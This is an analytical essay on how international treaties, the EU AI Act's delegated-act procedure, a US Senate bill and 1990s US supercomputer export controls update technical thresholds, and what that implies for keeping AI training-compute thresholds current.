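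### Shipping: counting silence as consent

Technical amendments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, once stalled more from neglect by governments than from opposition. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. As more countries joined, amendments came to need more acceptances than the convention itself had needed. Governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

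Under the replacement, tacit acceptance, an amendment adopted by the members takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object beforehand. For MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, adoption takes two thirds of the parties voting, and abstentions don't count. The parties then have at least ten months to object, according to the IMO's answers to common questions. The amendment fails if a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of world tonnage. Otherwise it comes into force six months later, but it doesn't bind governments that formally objected.

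The part of MARPOL on air pollution has 108 parties. Suppose 50 of them would formally accept an amendment, 10 would object and 48 would not reply. Under explicit acceptance the amendment fails, because it needs 72 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it passes, because blocking it would take 36 objections.

IMO amendments now generally come into force within 18 to 24 months. The exact time saved is hard to calculate because the older amendments never took effect on their own. Governments included them in a new safety convention in 1974, which came into force in 1980. The changes agreed in 1966 therefore took about 14 years to become binding, and those agreed in 1973 took about seven.

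The tonnage rule gives some small countries a lot of influence. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, where many foreign owners register their ships, together have more than two fifths of world tonnage. With one or two other countries that have large registries, they could stop an amendment that a hundred governments support.

The system still works for routine changes. At a session in spring 2026, governments adopted a new emission control area in the North-East Atlantic, where ships will have to use fuel with no more than 0.10% sulfur. The area comes into force on September 1, 2027, and the limits apply a year later, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

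Governments could have adopted this area six months earlier. Few objected to it, but it was in the same package as the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to set a falling limit on greenhouse gases from ship fuel and charge ships that exceed it. Determined opposition to that plan delayed the uncontroversial changes as well. Bundling a routine threshold update with a disputed reform risks the same delay.

The dispute over the framework soon turned to procedure. At the adoption meeting in October 2025, some governments proposed using explicit acceptance instead of tacit acceptance. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by BIMCO, a large association of shipowners, explains that the choice mattered because the draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance. Under explicit acceptance, some duties could have come into force after their intended start dates, or not at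 all.

The members never voted on that question, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year and the motion passed 57 to 49. A motion to adjourn needs only a simple majority, so opponents didn't need the third of the votes that would have defeated adoption, although they may well have had it. The United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions*. China had openly supported the plan (The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO*, 2026) but voted for the delay (CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*).

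The delay grew on December 4, 2026, when the IMO's environment committee finished its session without reconvening the adoption meeting. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that governments will negotiate a new text in April 2027, with rules in force in 2029, two years later than first planned. IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the choice not to force a vote. Governments still have to write guidelines and set up certification together, and he thinks a bitter vote would make that harder.

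That is a fair point about any rule that governments have to carry out themselves. It also shows the limits of tacit acceptance, which saves time after an amendment is adopted because governments that stay silent don't hold it up. Tacit acceptance can't help before adoption, and it can't overcome organized, vocal opponents.

### The four procedures side by side

The last row of the table shows how many times too high a compute threshold would be on the day it took effect if each procedure were used to update it. This assumes that the proposed threshold was exactly right when submitted and that training efficiency improved sixfold a year. The IMO figure counts time from adoption rather than submission, so the true figure would be higher.

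| | Montreal Protocol (adjustments) | Chemical Weapons Convention (schedules) | Rotterdam Convention (Annex III) | IMO (MARPOL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | proposal based on an assessment held at least every four years | proposal by any member | bans reported from two regions | proposal by a member |
| Expert input | assessment panels | Director-General's evaluation; advisory board if asked | committee must recommend | technical working groups of delegates |
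| Decision | consensus, otherwise two thirds with a double majority | no objection, otherwise the Conference by consensus or two thirds | consensus | two thirds, then no objection by a third of parties or half of tonnage |
| Time to legal effect | about 14 months | about 12 months at best; 20 for Novichok | about 5 months after agreement, which may never come | usually 18 to 24 months |
| Opt-out | none | none | none, but each country decides on its own imports | yes, by formal objection |
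| Dated change | HCFCs, adopted 2007, binding 2008 | Novichok, adopted 2019, binding 2020 | carbosulfan, listed and binding 2025 | North-East Atlantic area, adopted 2026, in force 2027 |
| Error at sixfold yearly progress | 8 | 19 for Novichok | no limit for a blocked proposal | 15 to 36 |

At threefold yearly progress, the threshold would be off by a factor of about 4 under the Montreal Protocol's timing, 6 under Novichok's and 5 to 9 under the IMO's. An adjustment procedure like the Montreal Protocol's would therefore keep a compute threshold within a factor of ten at either this rate or the faster one, if someone submitted a correct proposal. That condition may be hard to meet, because the Protocol's panels may take a year to report and the full assessment comes only every four years. Over four years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 81-fold at the slower rate and about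 1,300-fold at the faster one. An AI treaty could copy the Protocol's adjustment procedure, but it would need far more frequent assessments.

The share of votes required explains little of the difference in speed. The ozone, chemical weapons and shipping treaties all fall back on a two-thirds vote. Changes take longer when each government must ratify them separately or when a single government can block them. Governments took two years to vote on the WHO's cannabis advice, even though the vote needed only a simple majority, so a lower voting requirement doesn't guarantee speed either.

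### How far the comparison holds for AI

The ozone treaty has a good record partly because the chemicals it limits don't become more harmful during negotiations. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer today as it did in 1987, so if the parties fail to agree on a tighter limit, the old one still prevents as much damage as before. A compute threshold, by contrast, weakens while a vote is stalled.

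These treaties have done badly at covering new compounds that do the same job as listed ones, which are their closest equivalent to better training methods in AI. Governments added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention only after one was used in an attempted murder. When industry replaced CFCs with HCFCs and later with HFCs, governments needed a separate amendment to the Montreal Protocol to cover each substitute. Governments have been much quicker to tighten limits on chemicals already listed, but AI regulators constantly need to account for new methods that achieve the same result.

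Measurement is also easier in these fields. Inspectors can test a fuel sample for sulfur, and a chemical has a registry number and a known structure. The ozone treaty goes a step further by converting different chemicals into a common unit:

calculated level = tonnes × ozone-depleting potential

Under the Montreal Protocol, halon-1301, once common in fire extinguishers, has an ozone-depleting potential of 10, so 100 tonnes of it count as 1,000. The refrigerant HCFC-22 has a potential of 0.055, so 100 tonnes count as 5.5. The parties can change these potentials by adjustment when the science improves, without changing the limits.

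An AI treaty could borrow this approach by multiplying a training run's FLOP by an official efficiency factor and comparing the result with a fixed limit. If methods had become six times as efficient since the treaty began, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^26 and fall above a limit of 10^26. This has the same effect as cutting the limit to a sixth, but governments would vote on a measurement instead of the limit itself. The efficiency factor would be harder to establish than an ozone-depleting potential, which is a property of a molecule that any competent laboratory can study. Training efficiency depends on methods that companies keep secret, and outside estimates of it are very uncertain.

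These treaties have also mostly tightened limits. Loosening is so rare that when parties to the Stockholm Convention, a related treaty on long-lasting pollutants, reopened a listing in May 2025 to allow a new use in aircraft, many delegates insisted that it must not become a precedent, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). An AI threshold may need to go up as well as down, and the older treaties offer almost no evidence on whether their procedures would handle that well.

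Changing limits should be easier for AI in one respect, because much of the delay in the older treaties is there to give industry time to adapt. Large ships last about 25 years, and refrigerators need a substitute for any refrigerant that is restricted. An AI developer mostly needs notice before its next training run, which it plans months ahead, and only a handful of companies train the largest models. An AI treaty could reasonably use a waiting period of weeks, compared with six months in the Montreal Protocol and sixteen in MARPOL. If the Montreal procedure had one month's notice and one month's wait, and the paperwork took its usual two months, a change would take four months. If progress were sixfold a year, the error after four months would be a factor of 1.8.

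Substitutes are harder to find for more capable AI models than for HCFCs. Governments accepted the HCFC phase-out when alternatives were in sight and a fund covered much of the cost. They balked at the Net-Zero Framework, which relies on fuels that BIMCO points out are not readily available and will probably be very expensive. A developer barred from training a more capable model has no equivalent product to switch to. Specialized models could replace some uses, and leading countries could share the benefits of permitted models as the ozone fund shares money, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

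These treaties differ from AI governance most in what the great powers have at stake. When Russia and the United States agreed on Novichok, both had already officially renounced chemical weapons, so neither gave up anything it could openly say it wanted. Few of the limits in these treaties restrain a technology on which leading powers are competing for military and economic advantage. The Net-Zero Framework came closer than most because it threatened the interests of major oil producers, and countries have repeatedly failed to adopt it on schedule.

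An opt-out would do more damage to an AI treaty than to the shipping rules. If one of the 108 parties to the shipping rules objects to an amendment, its ships still call at foreign ports, where inspectors can check them. If the United States or China opted out of a lower compute limit, a large share of the world's biggest training runs would be exempt, and the other country would have a strong reason to opt out too. An AI treaty would therefore need changes that bind every party, as ozone adjustments do. But a great power that expects to lose a vote on such a change will want the treaty to require its explicit consent. In February 2026 a US transport official warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it adopted decisions without explicit acceptance. Six rounds of safety amendments had failed to take effect under the explicit acceptance procedure.

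## Letting a regulator change the number, subject to a veto

A national legislature that lacks the time or knowledge to keep revising a threshold can delegate the job. It writes the purpose and criteria into the law, an executive body sets the number, and the legislature keeps some way to block a number it dislikes. Lawmakers also have to choose whether a new number takes effect unless they object, or only if they explicitly approve it.

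Much then depends on whether a proposed change takes effect or lapses when legislators do nothing. Suppose that, under either rule, a parliament finds time to vote on one in five proposed changes and approves 80% of those. If a change needs approval, 16% of the changes (0.2 × 0.8) take effect. If a change takes effect unless parliament objects, only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) fail, and the other 96% take effect.

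This matters less where the executive controls the legislature's agenda. In Britain, some regulations stand unless either House of Parliament annuls them, and the House of Commons last did so in 1979. Others need the approval of both Houses, which they nearly always get because the government schedules the votes and usually has a majority in the Commons.

An American president has no such control over Congress. For about a decade before 1988, the Pentagon closed no major military base, because members of Congress protected the bases in their own districts. Congress then let an independent commission write lists of closures, each of which would take effect as a whole unless both chambers passed a resolution against it. All five lists written between 1988 and 2005 took effect.

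American law also limits the form a veto can take. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single chamber of Congress can't overturn an official's decision. Both chambers have to pass a resolution and send it to the president, who will usually side with the official. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override. Since 1996 Congress has had a faster procedure for rejecting new regulations, but used it successfully only once in the first 20 years.

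### How the EU can change its threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art. The text on the AI Act Service Desk gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. The Commission may raise or lower the number, and may supplement the benchmarks and indicators that show high-impact capabilities. In an early set of answers about the Act, the Commission said it could also add thresholds.

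However, Article 51(3) sets no deadline for updating the compute threshold. The European Commission can change both the threshold and the list of high-risk uses of AI without new legislation, but it only has to check every year whether the list needs changes. The Commission therefore makes the first judgment about when the threshold needs an update.

The European Commission's *Article 97* page describes the procedure. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts designated by each member state, but the experts don't get a vote. It then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council at the same time. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The new number enters into force if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they won't.

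The whole process takes six to nine months if drafting and consultation take three. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a number that was right at the start would be 2.4 to 3.8 times too high when it took effect. The error could be much larger under the FRONTIER Act's two-year reviews and rulemaking.

The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the term ends. Either institution can revoke the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

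### How hard it is to object

Parliament can object only with a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720. The Council needs a qualified majority to object. Since it would not be voting on a Commission proposal, the stricter version applies, which requires 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council therefore needs a supermajority to block a change, whereas most of the treaties and drafts discussed so far require one to make a change.

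A new threshold is much more likely to take effect if 20 governments must object to block it than if 20 must vote for it. Suppose, ignoring the population test, that each government independently opposes the threshold with probability 0.6. At least 20 would object only about 10% of the time, so the threshold would get through the Council about 90% of the time. If it needed 20 votes in favor, it would pass less than once in a thousand attempts.

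France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population. With Belgium they have more than 35%, so these three governments could prevent the Council from objecting to an increase in the threshold. But they would need at least 17 other governments to join them to block a cut.

Neither institution can edit the Commission's number. The Commission can therefore often set a number some distance from the one most legislators would choose, as can an official with the sole right to make proposals to a treaty council.

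In 2022 the Commission adopted a much more controversial delegated act, which classified some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments. Parliament rejected an objection to it that July, with 278 members in favor of the objection and 328 against. The objection needed 353 votes at the time, so it would have failed even if the two figures had been reversed.

### The effort to update 10^25

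Pressure for an update grew in July 2025, when the Commission published a code of practice to help companies comply with the Act. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, said they had written it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They wrote that the 10^25 threshold may have suited that scope when the Act passed, but that hundreds of models could exceed it within a few years.

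They suggested updating the number, exploring measures other than compute, and publishing enforcement priorities focused on risks specific to the most advanced models. They also wanted a fast way for a developer to show that its model did not belong in the group. Their statement did not give a new number, though MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarized it as a call for an increase. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26.

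France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, but mainly to lighten the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The Commission planned to brief member states on September 18. It preferred to update the threshold through its delegated power rather than through the Digital Omnibus, a wider package to simplify EU digital rules.

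Germany then questioned computing power as the measure, as well as the number. In a position paper, it asked for criteria beyond computing power, according to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*. The Council of the EU (2026) dates the position paper to October 23, 2025. The German industry federation BDI also asked for revised thresholds in *Simplifying the EU’s Digital Rulebook*.

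An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the broader criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. In late November the Service Desk's text of Article 51 still gave 10^25 as the threshold.

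At least until April, then, all of the delay came before Parliament or the Council could object. A rule that treats their silence as approval has no effect until the executive acts. The drafters of the safety chapter had warned that the AI Office had few staff, who constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was nobody's job to follow the frontier of AI development. They asked for a separate unit to do this.

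Meanwhile, the EU changed other parts of the Act through the full legislative procedure. The Commission proposed the AI part of the omnibus on November 19, 2025. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation 2026/1744, is dated July 8, and it entered into force on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The process took about eight months, roughly as long as a delegated act might. Legislators had a strong reason to hurry, because rules they wanted to postpone were due to apply on August 2. The omnibus did not change Article 51, and its only change to Article 97 was to add two unrelated powers to the list of those the Commission may use.

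### Was the delay harmful?

The delay may have done some good. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would have fallen below it, according to the company's figures for their training compute. The Commission would have had to identify such models and designate them one by one. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 avoided this, though apparently by luck, since Anthropic did not disclose how little compute it had used until December 2026.

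A low threshold burdens developers of less advanced models, who can use the Act's rebuttal procedure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can then submit evidence that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. Safeguards generally don't count as evidence, because they reduce the risk without changing what the model is. The extra duties apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold and end for that model only if the Commission accepts the developer's argument.

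Raising the threshold would spare these developers paperwork and uncertainty. But they have the evidence to rebut their classification and a reason to do so, while the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no reason to come forward. A low threshold that developers can rebut is therefore safer than a high one that relies on individual designations, provided the Commission answers rebuttals quickly.

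The Commission sets some related numbers without a veto. Its guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't learn or estimate the original compute and the original model poses systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Raising the main threshold to 10^26 would therefore raise this limit tenfold.

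Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI. She cited the scientific panel's advice and the Commission's guidance for companies on evaluating their models. The Commission was then reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. This review could supply the evidence for a better threshold, but it also takes up the time of officials who might otherwise draft one.

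### A change that has to wait for Congress

Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Secretary of Energy could replace the 10^26 threshold only if Congress passed a joint resolution, so inaction by Congress would block the change. Like a bill, the resolution would have to pass both chambers and be signed by the president, and opponents in the Senate can usually force supporters to find 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The Secretary's proposal would give Congress expert advice and a ready text, but Congress could already pass a new definition without either.

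The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If training efficiency improved threefold a year and Congress never voted on the definition, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the end, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold.

The case for explicit approval is stronger here than in the EU because the duties are heavier, and it is reasonable to want elected legislators to decide who faces them. Biometric Update explains that developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy a covered model without taking part in the government's testing program, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

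Congress could keep that control and still make a decision more likely by guaranteeing itself a vote. For trade agreements, it has used procedures that set deadlines, limit debate and rule out amendments. Under a similar procedure for the Secretary's proposals, Congress would have to reject a change openly to stop it.

### Export controls on fast computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US system of export controls on powerful computers. The government wanted to keep these computers out of foreign weapons programs without blocking sales of ordinary machines. It measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

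The formula took each processor's calculating rate and adjusted it for the length of the numbers it handled:

adjustment = 1/3 + (word length in bits) / 96

A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a 32-bit operation counted as two thirds of one. When processors shared memory, the first processor counted in full and each additional one counted at 75%. A computer with 16 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each was rated at 1,000 × (1 + 15 × 0.75), or 12,250 MTOPS.

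In early 1994 the Clinton administration raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. From January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia. Exporters needed a license to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers there, or above 7,000 to civilian ones.

Exporters had to judge for themselves which customers were military. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a license. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for 1998 by requiring exporters to give the government ten days' notice before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If an agency objected, the sale needed a license.

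The president could raise the notice level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable machines, what military uses the newly exempt computers might have, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect unless Congress passed a law against it during the wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

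| Level for Tier 3 countries (MTOPS) | Announced | In force | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | October 1995 | January 1996; notice duty from 1998 | none |
| 6,500 | July 1999 | January 2000 | 180 days |
| 12,500 | February 2000 | August 2000 | 180 days |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | February 2001 | 180 days |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | March 2001 | 60 days |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | March 2002 | 60 days |

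Congress blocked none of these changes. The level rose 95-fold in about six years, multiplying by roughly 2.1 each year. Even so, the 180-day wait kept outdated levels in force. Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that went on sale in the autumn of 1999, exceeded the existing level of 2,000 MTOPS. The president had already announced an increase to 6,500, but it did not take effect until January. A year later, the president announced a level of 85,000 before the previous increase, to 28,000, had taken effect.

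### Faster updates to a failing measure

The system kept the number fairly current, but in 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, found serious faults in how the government had justified the 1996 system. The administration had relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which argued that the government could no longer control many computers effectively. The GAO found that the study lacked good evidence for this claim and that the administration had not properly assessed how countries of concern might use them.

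The GAO reached a similar conclusion about the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress focused on how widely such computers would be available and did not adequately cover their military uses or their effect on national security, although the law required both. The GAO published this criticism in August 2002, but the new level had been in force since March, so Congress could not have used the findings during its 60-day wait.

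A more basic problem was that MTOPS rated one machine at a time. Suppose a buyer in 2000 wanted the 16-processor computer from the earlier example, which was rated at 12,250 MTOPS, above the notice level of 6,500. The buyer could instead order four machines, each with four of the same processors. Each machine would be rated at 1,000 × (1 + 3 × 0.75), or 3,250 MTOPS, so the exporter wouldn't have to notify anyone. The buyer could then connect the machines with ordinary networking equipment. The cluster would be slower than the single computer for some tasks, but nearly as good for tasks that divide easily into separate parts.

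In December 2000 the GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective for this reason and that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure. It urged the Defense Department to bring in experts to look for alternatives. But the government raised the MTOPS level twice more and kept the measure until April 2006. The United States coordinated these controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 exporting governments that decides by consensus and did not agree on a replacement until December 2005.

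The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only floating-point calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplied the speed of vector processors, which were typical of specialized supercomputers, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The first limit for Tier 3 countries was 0.75 weighted teraFLOPS. A machine with ordinary processors could therefore reach 0.75 / 0.3, or 2.5 trillion calculations per second, before it needed a license, while one with vector processors could reach only about 0.83 trillion. This separated specialized machines from common business computers better than MTOPS had, but it did not stop anyone from connecting small machines into a large cluster.

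Training compute avoids the clustering problem because it counts the operations of a whole run, however many machines perform them. But developers can still get around a compute threshold by distilling models or relying more on inference. A power to change only the number would not help with this. The EU's power is better here because the Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators.

AI thresholds may also need to move in the opposite direction from MTOPS levels. An outdated MTOPS level covered ordinary computers, so large manufacturers had a reason to lobby for an increase. When an outdated AI threshold misses efficient, dangerous models, the companies that build them benefit, and the people at risk may not know about the gap. If officials mainly respond to complaints, they will hear many more arguments for raising the number than for lowering it.

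### Accountability, lobbying and the courts

Critics of delegation object that unelected officials decide which companies have legal duties. In the EU, 19 of the 27 governments could oppose a new threshold and still be unable to block it in the Council. One reply is that elected legislators chose the purpose and criteria, and can revoke the power. But revoking it takes the same majorities as objecting to a threshold, and legislators generally can't amend the Act until the Commission proposes an amendment.

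A company that wants a higher threshold also has fewer people to persuade when one office sets it. But companies can lobby legislators too, and legislators don't have to explain their votes. The law can require an official to publish evidence for each change, as it required the president to do for MTOPS, and an independent body can then check that evidence. The check has to come before the objection period ends, and the GAO's 2002 review came five months too late. If AI progress is sixfold a year, a 60-day wait makes a threshold about 1.3 times too high, and a 180-day wait makes it about 2.4 times too high. Requiring the independent review alongside the proposal would give legislators the evidence without the longer wait.

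Companies or governments can also challenge a new number in court. EU law reserves the essential elements of a policy for the legislature, a principle that the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) cites in its argument about the code of practice. Changing 10^25 to another figure should be fairly safe, because Article 51(3) expressly allows it. Replacing compute with a quite different measure, such as the number of users, would be riskier. A lawsuit does not necessarily stop a delegated act from applying. Austria challenged the gas and nuclear act in 2022, but the act stayed in force while the case was pending, and the EU's General Court dismissed the challenge in September 2025.

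Governments can also sue the Commission for failing to act. An EU law required it to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, through a delegated act, by December 13, 2013. It missed the deadline, and Sweden won a case against it two years later, but the Commission didn't adopt the criteria until September 2017. A similar case over the AI threshold would be harder to win, because Article 51(3) requires an update only "when necessary", and a government would have to prove that one was. If the article set a fixed date, the government would only have to show that the Commission had missed it.
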